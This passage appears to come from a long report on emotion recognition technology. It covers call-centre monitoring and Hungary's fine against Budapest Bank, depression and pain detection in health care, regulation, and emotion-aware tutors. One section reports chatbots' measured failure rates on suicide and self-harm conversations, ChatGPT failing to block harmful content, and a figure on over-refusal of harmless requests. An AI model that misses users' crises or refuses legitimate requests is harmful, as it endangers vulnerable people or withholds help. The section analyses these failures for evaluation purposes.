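A common prompt is to show empathy, but Labat and colleagues found that customers often stayed angry or annoyed after apologies and expressions of empathy. Neutral or grateful messages more often followed explanations, requests for information and offers of help. Operators probably apologised most when they had no solution to offer, so this doesn't prove that apologies are useless. But the broadband customer is likely to value a confirmed appointment more than a sympathetic tone.

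The evidence is better for AI tools that do not depend on recognising emotion. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues (2025) studied a financial services company that introduced in stages AI feedback on agents' performance, which guided their training. This let them compare agents who had the feedback with those who did not yet have it. Handling time fell by 10% and customer satisfaction rose slightly. In another workplace study, reported by Quartz, agents with an AI assistant resolved almost 14% more cases per hour and were less likely to quit. Customers also treated them better. The designers had made the assistant favour empathetic replies, which it could suggest without labelling the caller's emotion.

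Protecting agents from abusive callers is a good aim, but agents don't need software to tell them a caller is swearing at them. A button that lets the agent end or transfer the call would be simpler and would not produce false alarms. Emotion detection is more useful when a supervisor can't listen to fifty calls at once, or when agents fear a penalty for hanging up. It is most useful on automated lines, where no employee can hear that the caller is frustrated.

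### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank did not tell customers who phoned its service line that it was analysing their emotions. Hungary's data protection authority learned of this during another procedure and opened an investigation in 2021. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2022), the investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021.

The bank recorded every customer service call, and each night its software analysed the new recordings. According to the European Data Protection Board's online summary of the case, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this produced a list of people ranked by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. The software looked for keywords, silences and people talking over each other, and analysed speed, volume and tone. Employees then chose customers from the list to call back and ask what had gone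 wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

The software also analysed employees' voices. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the bank used the results to rate the quality of work as well as to prevent complaints. If the software misread a customer who was loud but content, the customer might receive an unnecessary phone call, while the agent might receive a poor rating.

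The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and complaint prevention but gave no real information about voice analysis. The bank argued that an explanation would make the introduction to each call too long. Customers also had no way to object. The bank's own impact assessment had rated the analysis as high risk, but the authority found that the assessment offered no real measures to reduce that risk.

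The assessment also stated that the bank made no automated decisions, since employees chose whom to call. The authority disagreed because the ranking influenced their choice. Lewis Silkin considers this a questionable reading of the law, which refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But the authority's view is a reasonable description of how people use such lists, because an employee is unlikely to call the customer at the bottom.

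The bank claimed a legitimate interest in keeping customers and working more efficiently, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed this against customers' rights. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority also considered the technology too inadequate to achieve the bank's aims proportionately. This was a legal judgement, not a measured error rate. DLA Piper reports that the authority considered freely given, informed consent the only lawful basis for analysing emotion in voices. The authority did not rule all AI analysis of customer calls unlawful.

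On 8 February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank also had to limit its analysis of employees to what was necessary and inform them about it. The fine was still Hungary's highest under EU data protection law in May 2025, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025). A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). CMS states that appeals against the country's highest fines have been quite successful, but does not give the outcome of this one.

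### Employees under emotional monitoring

Call-centre agents have to sound friendly whatever they feel. Sociologists call this emotional labour, which means managing one's emotions and how one shows them as part of a job. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports interviews with 15 American workers, who regarded emotion recognition by employers as a deep violation of privacy. The paper concludes that the technology can enforce emotional labour, for example by making workers look happy when they are sad.

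Better accuracy would not necessarily help workers. Software that detects every trace of irritation in an agent's voice would enforce cheerfulness more strictly than software that makes mistakes. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) argue that some harms to workers would remain even if the software were accurate and unbiased. Their participants expected either to perform the required emotions or to refuse, for example by quitting.

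Bias would add to the burden on some agents. Roemmich and colleagues list unequal emotional labour by gender and race among the harms. If software scores one agent's normal voice as less warm than a colleague's, that agent has to put on more cheerfulness to get the same score.

Employers sometimes present monitoring as a way to improve well-being. In research summarised by the University of Michigan School of Information, a third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves in hypothetical examples of emotion recognition at work. Workers also described anxiety and the distraction of trying to make the system read them favourably, which could lower their performance. In another article from the school, one participant with several health conditions said that being analysed "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

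These studies are better at identifying possible harms than at measuring how common they are. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate a rate, and people may respond differently to a real system than to a hypothetical one. The 13 call-centre employees who ignored their emotion classifier seem to have found it more irrelevant than oppressive, but an employee can ignore a prompt on a screen much more easily than a score that affects their pay.

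Employers can grade agents on whether they solved the problem and followed procedure, without scoring their emotions. Automating these checks can introduce errors too, and *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) warns that errors can misroute customers or overlook failures of procedure. But if the software wrongly reports that an agent forgot to confirm the broadband customer's new appointment, the agent can point to the moment in the recording where they confirmed it. An agent marked down for sounding cold has no comparable way to prove the software wrong.

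## Emotion recognition in health care

In health care, emotion recognition software is often meant to detect a disorder or pain rather than an emotion. Testers can check it against a better standard than observers' votes. For depression, the usual standard is a structured interview in which a clinician asks set questions about each symptom. A quicker option is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate how often they have had each of nine problems in the past two weeks, giving a total score from 0 to 27.

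These yardsticks also contain errors. Clinicians can disagree about a diagnosis, and no blood test or scan can settle the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) notes that in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

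### Illness changes expression

A system trained on healthy people can mistake symptoms of illness for emotions, just as it can misread autistic people. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and flatten the voice, so a patient who is enjoying a visit may look bored or sad. Depression can slow speech and lengthen pauses. A person with dementia may grimace and be unable to explain why.

Illness may also hide emotion. In *Facial and Vocal Expressions During Clinical Interviews Suggest an Emotional Modulation Paradox*, Villanueva-Valle, Díaz and colleagues (2021) used the program FaceReader to analyse interviews with five women who had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, and five who did not. The average sadness score was 0.05 for the patients and 0.13 for the others. The researchers suggest that the patients held back their sadness to gain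 acceptance. If so, a clinician who trusted the score would underestimate distress in patients who are prone to self-harm. But the study included only ten women, four of the five patients were taking psychiatric medication, and the analysis did not include the women's own reports of how sad they felt.

### Depression from 25 seconds of speech

Kintsugi, a Californian startup, developed software that screens for depression by analysing how people speak rather than what they say. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested it on 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada, whom they recruited through social media and paid $5 each. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and then spoke for at least 25 seconds in answer to the question "How was your day?" Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and had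 equity in it.

The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of the recordings and evaluated it on the other 4,456. The model gave each recording a score from 0 to 1. The software reported that it had detected signs of depression if the score was above 0.5631, and that it had not if the score was below 0.4449. For scores in between, it returned "Further Evaluation Recommended", leaving the decision to a clinician. The researchers counted a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as moderate to severe depression.

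The software was undecided about 920 people, or roughly 20%. For the rest, its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%. These rates imply approximately the following numbers:

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of depression detected | 1,150 | 510 |
| Not detected | 463 | 1,413 |

Both rates exclude the undecided cases. The software gave the right answer for 72% of the people it classified, but for only 58% of everyone in the evaluation. If about 45% of the undecided group had high PHQ-9 scores, as in the whole sample, the software detected 57% of all the people with high scores.

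Leaving out undecided cases is reasonable if a clinician then assesses those patients. How much work the software saves a clinic depends partly on how common depression is among its patients. Just over 45% of the participants scored above the cut-off, whereas about 8.6% of Americans have a major depressive episode. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 8.6% of whom would score 10 or more, and the software cannot classify 200 of them. Among the other 800, it would correctly flag 49 people, wrongly flag 194 and miss 20. If the clinic gave the PHQ-9 to everyone whom the software flagged or could not classify, 443 patients would still need to complete it. The software would spare 557 people a short questionnaire but miss 20 cases, in addition to any cases the questionnaire missed.

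That could still be an improvement for a clinic that screens almost nobody, and Mazur and colleagues estimate that fewer than 4% of primary care visits include depression screening. It would be a poor replacement in a clinic that already gives every patient the questionnaire.

The software missed 41% of men with high PHQ-9 scores and 26% of women with high scores. It also raised fewer false alarms for men (specificity was 83.9%, compared with 68.9% for women), so it seems to have generally given men lower scores. The researchers suggest that the training set included too few men (27%) or that the software associated masculine voices with a lower risk of depression. Abstention did not correct this. According to Mazur and colleagues' supplementary data, men made up 27.3% of the undecided cases and 27.9% of the sample, so the software was no more likely to abstain for men even though it missed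 a larger share of them.

The PHQ-9 is also only a screening test, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% for depression. If its errors and the software's errors were independent, the software would flag 66% of people who really have depression (0.88 × 71.3% + 0.12 × 26.5%) and clear 68% of those who don't. The errors may not be independent, since someone who plays down their symptoms on a form might also sound cheerful on a recording.

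### What happened to Kintsugi

Kintsugi later compared its software with clinicians' interviews, which are a better standard than a questionnaire. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meeting in November 2025, reports that the software was undecided for 35% of patients. The company argued that answers for the remaining 65% would be a 15-fold increase on current screening. But this compares the share of patients who would get an answer, right or wrong, with the share who are screened now, and it assumes that every clinic would use the product. A developer can also make software look more accurate by widening the undecided range, so a buyer should compare products at the same undecided rate.

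The slides describe the software as "invisible to the patient" because it would run in the background of an ordinary call. That saves time, but a patient who doesn't know about the analysis can't refuse it or mention that they have a cold.

Kintsugi ran out of money before it could sell a cleared product. Its founder, Grace Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that it would close and release most of its work for free. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed its final application. Chang told The Verge that much of the time went on teaching the FDA about AI (Hart, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*). Government shutdowns caused further delay.

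Anyone can now download the successor model, the *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, so independent tests are possible. Its developers trained and evaluated it on about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people. Users can choose how many cases it leaves undecided. The model is documented only for recordings of one person speaking English, although the slides described the product as "language-agnostic".

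Employers and insurers can also download the model. Chang considers underuse a more realistic risk than misuse, because the organisations with most reason to abuse the model also face the highest barriers to deploying it. But an employer that used it would probably be wrong about most of the people the model flagged. In the clinic example, only one in five flagged patients had a high PHQ-9 score, and an employer has no clinician to check the others.

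### Other research on voice and depression

Much of the research on detecting depression relies on one small family of datasets. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC, a collection of recorded interviews, or from datasets derived from it. One version, E-DAIC, has 56 people in its official test set. If a model were right about 75% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 86%, which means that many published improvements could be due to chance. The audit recommends testing models on other collections without further training before anyone treats the problem as solved.

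Larger studies in ordinary care have begun. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, evaluated a different company's model, which uses words as well as tone. They describe most earlier research as small feasibility studies in controlled settings. Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, still found a lack of studies that follow patients over time or include patients who don't speak English. Following the same patient may be the more promising use, because it allows comparison with that person's usual voice.

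### Pain in people who cannot report it

Asking is the best way to find out how much pain someone is in, but a person with advanced dementia may not be able to answer. Nurses then use observation scales, which score signs such as grimacing, groaning and guarding part of the body. If staff miss the pain, it goes untreated, and they may mistake the agitation it causes for a symptom of dementia and sedate the patient.

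Automated systems usually start by locating landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. They then estimate the strength of particular muscle movements. A common formula, the Prkachin and Solomon pain intensity score, adds up four of them:

Pain score = brow lowering + the stronger of cheek raising and eyelid tightening + the stronger of nose wrinkling and upper-lip raising + eye closure

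Eye closure counts as 0 or 1 and the other three terms run from 0 to 5, so the maximum is 16. Someone with brow lowering of 3, eyelid tightening of 2, nose wrinkling of 1 and open eyes would score 6. The score measures facial expression, so it can miss severe pain in a person whose face is still, particularly if the pain is chronic or the person has Parkinson's disease.

Many researchers have trained and tested their pain-recognition models on the public part of the UNBC-McMaster archive, which contains videos of 25 adults with shoulder pain. More than four-fifths of the frames have a pain score of zero, so a model could be over 80% accurate without ever detecting pain. The participants could also describe their own pain, so even a good result would not show that a model works for patients who cannot.

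PainChek, an Australian phone app, was designed to assess pain in people with dementia. The camera checks for nine facial signs of pain, and a carer answers 33 questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and physical condition. In 2017 Atee and colleagues, who helped to develop the app, reported a correlation of about 0.88 between its scores and those from an established scale, which also relies on an observer. This supports the app as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the camera can detect pain, because most of the items came from the carer.

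Face analysis works less well on some of the people who need it most. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (2019), Taati and colleagues found that software located facial landmarks less accurately on older adults with dementia than on those without. Such errors affect later steps in the analysis, because software that misplaces an eyebrow can also misjudge whether the person has lowered it.

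A system may detect pain better if it compares a person's expression with a reference picture of the same person. *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia Using Pairwise and Contrastive Training* (Rezaei et al., 2021) describes a system that does this. It did much better than the alternatives tested, especially on people with dementia. But the reference picture has to show the person free of pain, which is hard to confirm for someone who can't report it. A care home could therefore use such a system to decide whom a nurse should examine first, but it should not withhold pain relief because of a low score.

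### How rare distress is in chatbot conversations

Chatbots have to detect distress among a very large number of ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

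Such small rates are hard to measure. Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. A detector that found all 700 but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would add 999 false cases, raising the estimated rate to 0.17%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Companies therefore also test their models on invented or selected conversations with a high risk of failure. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October version of GPT-5 responded as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

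Long conversations cause more misses than single messages. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested both:

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

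Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of the single messages and 14% of the longer conversations, which varied in severity. A buyer who saw only the single-message result could underestimate the failure rate in longer conversations tenfold. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, such as those about suicide prevention research, so false alarms were rare by this measure.

Anthropic also runs a classifier that displays a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. It is designed to react to fictional scenarios too, so a novelist may see the banner. Anthropic gives no error rates for this classifier.

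In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new training and short notes about earlier warning signs had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. When the signs were spread across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI did not publish the original rates of safe responses, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most responses unsafe.

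### Clinicians disagree about the right response

Someone has to decide which responses are appropriate in these tests, and clinicians often disagree. The 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported between its experts includes agreement by chance. If the experts judged half the replies desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged 80% desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

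Jafari and colleagues found agreement near the bottom of that range. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have almost nothing in common, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists agreed most on replies about ADHD and least on replies about suicide and self-harm.

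In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One approach put safety first, another aimed to keep the person engaged, and another gave more weight to culture. A reply that immediately directs a user to a crisis line could score 5 under the first approach and 1 under the second. Averaging the scores to 3 would rate the reply as mediocre, which neither psychiatrist thinks it is. Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep the individual ratings.

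Other studies show that agreement can be much better. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test called VERA-MH, in which clinicians rated simulated conversations with chatbots and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The three psychiatrists who rated single replies may therefore have had an unusually difficult task, and clearer criteria and more context may help. But even in VERA-MH, 27.5% of disagreements were between one clinician who chose "Best Practice" and another who chose "High Potential for Harm".

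Clinicians can disagree about a conversation even before they judge the chatbot's reply. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, three clinicians rated each conversation. Agreement among all three was 0.55, and the study attributes the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a safety criterion applies. A developer who trains a detector on these judgements has to decide whether a conversation that worried one of the three clinicians counts as a crisis.

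The rule for combining clinicians' judgments can change the published miss rate. Suppose two clinicians each judge 10 of a chatbot's 100 replies unsafe, but only four replies appear on both lists. They agree on 88 of the 100 replies. The miss rate is 4% if both clinicians must judge a reply unsafe for it to count, and 16% if one is enough. A company that publishes one rate should state which rule it used.

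### A missed crisis and a false one

When an AI system fails to detect a user's crisis, the result can be a death. The company may learn of the failure only afterwards, because the system raised no alert for the user to complain about. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had failed to block some content because its classifier underestimated the severity, and began to adjust the thresholds. According to OpenAI, a California court has since combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

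A false alarm that only displays a helpline number may briefly irritate a novelist. If the chatbot stops discussing the subject, someone who wanted to talk about their grief may feel rejected. Jafari and colleagues warn that a generic refusal can also fail a person who really is in danger. An unnecessary visit from the police can frighten or injure someone, and may discourage them from mentioning such feelings again.

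False alarms can lead staff to miss real crises later. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, a representative of the American Psychiatric Association pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts. If a hospital lowers its alert threshold to catch every crisis, its staff may stop reading the warnings.

In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, a classifier identified possible crises and staff also read every message in near real time. Staff could therefore catch crises that the classifier missed, which they couldn't do by reviewing only flagged messages. Reading every message would be impractical for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It would take less work for clinicians to read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag, but when one user in 700 is at risk, even a sample of 7,000 users would include only about ten who are.

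Human review also has limits. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Clinicians can confirm that a message mentions suicide more reliably than they can predict what its sender will do.

### Glasses that help autistic children read faces

People can also use emotion recognition software to interpret someone else's emotions. Superpower Glass, which Stanford researchers built on Google's smart glasses, analyses the face of the person that a child wearing it is looking at and reports the emotion it detects to the child.

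In 2019, Voss and colleagues published *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a randomised trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving behavioural therapy. The researchers assigned 40 of them to use the glasses at home as well, in 20-minute sessions four times a week for six weeks. These children improved by 4.58 points more than the others on a standard scale of social skills, a modest gain given the scale's standard deviation of 15. Differences on the other three main measures also favoured the glasses but were not statistically significant.

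The score on the social skills scale came from parents' answers, and the parents knew whether their child had the glasses. Families without the glasses received no substitute activity. The benefit may have come partly from parents' expectations or from the extra hours of play with their children. A trial in which some glasses gave random or no emotion cues would show whether the readings themselves helped.

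Mistakes are easier to correct with the glasses than in a clinic or call centre. If the glasses label a concentrating mother "angry", the child can ask whether she is, and nobody has to record the answer. But a child who trusts the glasses and doesn't ask may learn the software's mistakes.

### What medical device regulators require

The US FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) explains that a new kind of diagnostic tool may need a "De Novo" review, the route Kintsugi was pursuing for its voice software. The agency has already authorised aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism. The chair excluded general-purpose chatbots from the meeting's discussion, although many people use them for emotional support.

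The committee's outside experts considered a prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression. They recommended trials to measure how often it misses safety problems, and monitoring after release in case its performance changes. They were far more cautious about software that would diagnose depression without a clinician, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which they believed current AI could not do reliably. They wanted even stronger evidence for children.

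The FDA has not yet turned this advice into rules. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from a company that sells a mental health app, reports that the agency had published no guidance on the subject by 29 September 2026. None of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared a diabetes app in which patients talk to a language model, but the law firm Steptoe points out that a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin doses. A therapy chatbot's treatment can't easily be separated from the language model in this way, because the conversation is the treatment.

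The European Union also regulates medical software according to the maker's intended purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that helps clinicians decide whether a patient is suicidal could therefore face much stricter checks than one that helps them choose whom to screen for mild depression. Medical uses are exempt from the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

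Both systems place the heaviest burden on companies that make a medical claim. Kintsugi spent years seeking permission to tell doctors that a patient might be depressed. A general chatbot can respond to a suicidal user without such permission if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product.

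## Emotion recognition in education

Developers of emotion recognition for schools and universities mostly try to detect boredom, confusion, frustration and engagement. These states are partly feelings and partly ways of thinking about a task, so they fit poorly into Ekman's six emotions. A confused student, for example, has noticed that something doesn't make sense. *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0*, a manual for classroom observers by Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, points out that many of the basic emotions are rare in classrooms and that the common ones seem to have little connection with learning.

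### Why the right response is not obvious

Boredom tends to go with poorer learning and engaged concentration with better learning, but confusion can go with either. In *I Feel Your Pain*, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues describe two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, in which students discussed flawed scientific studies with an animated tutor and an animated fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other. Students who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, while contradictions that confused nobody made no difference. The researchers controlled the contradictions but not who became confused, so some of the gain may have come from students who were paying closer attention anyway.

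A tutor that clears up confusion as soon as it appears could therefore take away a chance to learn. But confusion helps only if the student can resolve it, and a frown doesn't show whether they can.

Boredom is hard to respond to because it has opposite causes. Some students are bored because the work is too easy, and others because it is so hard that they have given up. D'Mello and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which researchers told students who were weak at maths how useful the subject would be in their lives. The students valued maths less afterwards, because they found the message threatening.

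A still face is ambiguous too, since a student who stares at the screen may be concentrating or daydreaming. *DAiSEE* (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the commercial program Affdex, when run on videos of students, rated some as attentive although their eyes were closed or they were looking away. The program gave an engagement score of zero to another student whom psychologists had judged to be engaged.

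### Webcams and activity logs

Some systems use a webcam or classroom camera to analyse a student's face, gaze and posture, while others use only the log of what the student does in learning software. *From disengagement to re-engagement* lists response times, hint requests and sequences of errors among the useful signals. A student who clicks through every hint until the answer appears is probably "gaming the system", or exploiting the software to advance without learning.

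Log-based systems do not need a camera, and the log shows which problem the student was working on when the trouble began. But a two-minute pause looks the same in the log whether the student is thinking, talking to a neighbour or reading a magazine. A camera might detect the magazine, but it would not show why the student was reading it.

Both designs depend on human labels. Developers of log-based detectors often get these labels from observers who follow the BROMP method. An observer stands in the classroom, looks at one student at a time in a fixed order, and records the first behaviour and first emotion they see. The observer judges from the student's face, posture, words, work and interactions with others. Researchers then match each observation to the log for the same moment and train a model to predict the observer's label from the student's clicks.

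To qualify, a new observer codes students alongside a certified trainer, usually for at least 60 observations. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) must reach 0.6 for behaviour and, separately, for emotion. The calculation excludes any observation that either person marked "?", which probably raises kappa because those tend to be the hard cases. The manual also acknowledges that no gold standard exists for emotions and that students might describe their own differently, so the labels record the emotion an observer perceives.

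### Crowd labels for webcam video

Gupta and colleagues' DAiSEE dataset is a common source of labels for camera systems. They recorded 112 university students, aged 18 to 30, watching one educational and one recreational video, and cut the recordings into ten-second clips. Ten online workers rated each clip for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers offered no neutral option because workers in early trials had chosen it when they were unsure.

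Psychologists labelled 1,157 of the clips, and the researchers excluded workers whose agreement with the psychologists (weighted kappa) was below 0.5. This left a median of four ratings per clip, and they then dropped clips with fewer than four ratings, which reduced the dataset from 12,583 clips to 9,068. The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the clips that both groups had rated. Agreement is probably lower on the other clips, because the researchers had used the psychologists' labels to choose which workers to keep.

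Some levels are also much more common in the labels than others. The table compares the best model in the original study with a program that, for each state, gives every clip the most common level. This program's figures come from the whole dataset, so they may differ slightly for the test clips.

| State | Always choosing the commonest level | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 43% | 54% |
| Confusion | 66% | 72% |
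| Engagement | 49% | 58% |
| Frustration | 77% | 79% |

When Gupta and colleagues reduced the four levels of engagement to "engaged" and "not engaged", accuracy rose to 94.6%, but always answering "engaged" would have scored 94.3%. Developers still use the dataset. *ViBED-Net* (2025) describes it as a benchmark for engagement detection, although the paper lists the dataset's fourth state as excitement instead of frustration.

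### Whether responding to emotion helps students learn

The best-known test is of Affective AutoTutor, which Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and others developed from an earlier tutoring program, AutoTutor. The original teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through typed or spoken conversation and adapts to what the student seems to know. The affective version also infers boredom, confusion and frustration from the conversation and the student's face and body movements, and responds with encouragement and an animated expression. It might tell a bored student, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes," and promise to help them get through it.

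In the trial, 84 learners had two 30-minute sessions with one of the two versions of the tutor. The affective tutor helped students who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. In the first session, it was less effective than the original for students who already knew a lot. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of tutor and prior knowledge had only about 21 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

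Other trials that D'Mello and colleagues review gave mixed results. GazeTutor used an eye tracker to detect when students looked away, told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. Its 48 learners answered deep questions better with this feature than without it. But students with high scholastic aptitude gained most, and those with low aptitude did slightly worse. In a study of 61 children, an animated companion that mirrored their expressions and offered emotional support had no significant overall effect on frustration, motivation or perseverance. Later analyses suggested that it made girls less frustrated, but with only seven or eight children in each group, that could easily be chance.

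A trial of a physics tutor called UNC-ITSPOKE divided 72 learners into three groups. The first received extra explanations when their answers were correct but their voice and words suggested uncertainty. The second received extra explanations at random moments, and the third received none. Including the second group helped separate the value of detecting uncertainty from the value of more teaching. The first group learned slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detection errors reduced how often the tutor responded, so the trial does not show whether a more accurate detector would have helped.

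Teachers can also try to change how students feel without first detecting their emotions. In another experiment, 93 people studied the US Constitution. Some imagined they were checking it for errors as part of a job application to a law firm. They learned more, and reported less confusion and frustration, than people given no such instruction. They also learned more than people who checked for errors without imagining the job, so the imagined job itself seems to have helped.

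### Tutors built on language models

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths tutor that infers emotion from a student's messages and webcam. The tutor classifies the emotion as positive, neutral or negative, then instructs a language model either to challenge the student or to motivate them. The paper is inconsistent about whether a neutral student is challenged or motivated.

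The tutor's emotion estimates are rough. Annotators initially agreed only moderately on the emotions in students' messages (kappa 0.40), and the text model was 62% accurate. The face model was 76% accurate on 189 pictures. When one model detects an emotion and the other outputs "neutral", the tutor always uses the emotion, which increases false alarms. If each model wrongly detected an emotion in 20% of neutral students, and their errors were independent, the combined system would do so for 36%.

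The researchers tested the text-only version by having another model compare the tutor's replies with reference replies. When the tutor used Google's LearnLM, adding emotion information and teaching advice raised the share of comparisons it won from 59% to 82% with a simple prompt, but the share stayed at 46% with a more complex one. A smaller model did worse when it received only the emotion, falling from 28% to 21% with the simple prompt and from 33% to 12% with the complex one. Adding advice on how to respond raised these figures to 37% and 35%. The advice may therefore account for most of the improvement, but the comparison didn't include a version with advice and no emotion label. The scores also reflect a model's judgments of the replies and don't measure learning.

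An AI tutor can be effective without a webcam. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial of chat-based maths tutoring with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from the AI tutor, LearnLM, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.

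A tutor can also respond to mistakes, which are much easier to detect than feelings. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a language model that asked questions after every wrong answer until the student reached the right one. Students learned more of the skills they practised, became more interested and were less frustrated. They also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may explain part of the gain. A personalised explanation of each error alone had no detectable benefit over a generic one.

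*From disengagement to re-engagement* cites learning gains of up to 15 percentage points from tutors that adapt to several kinds of signal, including faces, voices and activity logs. The 15-point gain is the best result, and such systems often change the teaching as well as adding emotion detection. A trial would need a random condition like UNC-ITSPOKE's to show whether the teaching changes or the emotion detection helped.

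### The Moodle study

*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) reports much stronger results. The researchers added emotion recognition to Moodle, a widely used learning platform, at a university in Ecuador. The system analysed students' faces, voices and writing, sent them messages of encouragement or advice, and gave teachers a summary of the class's emotions. It used federated learning, in which each student's device trains its own copy of the model and sends only the changes to a central server, so the recordings never leave the device. The server then averages the changes from all the devices.

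The paper reports an F1 of 86%, a 15% rise in participation and a 12% rise in academic performance. The 12% is a relative increase. Average grades rose 8.5 points, from 71.2 to 79.7, between a semester without the system and one with it.

The study had no control group, so the rise could have come from easier exams, different courses or students settling into university. The researchers did not test whether the rise was statistically significant, and they acknowledge that the study does not establish cause and effect. They nonetheless describe a "measurable impact on student outcomes" in their conclusion. They could have tested whether the system helped by using it in some classes and not others in the same semester, with the same exams.

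Students whom the system labelled motivated had average grades of 85%, and those it labelled frustrated had 65%. Good grades can motivate students, so this doesn't show that motivation raised their grades. The system also checked its predictions against later changes in a student's participation or grades. If the developers used these checks to adjust the model, it could have learned to label successful students motivated, which would make the comparison partly circular.

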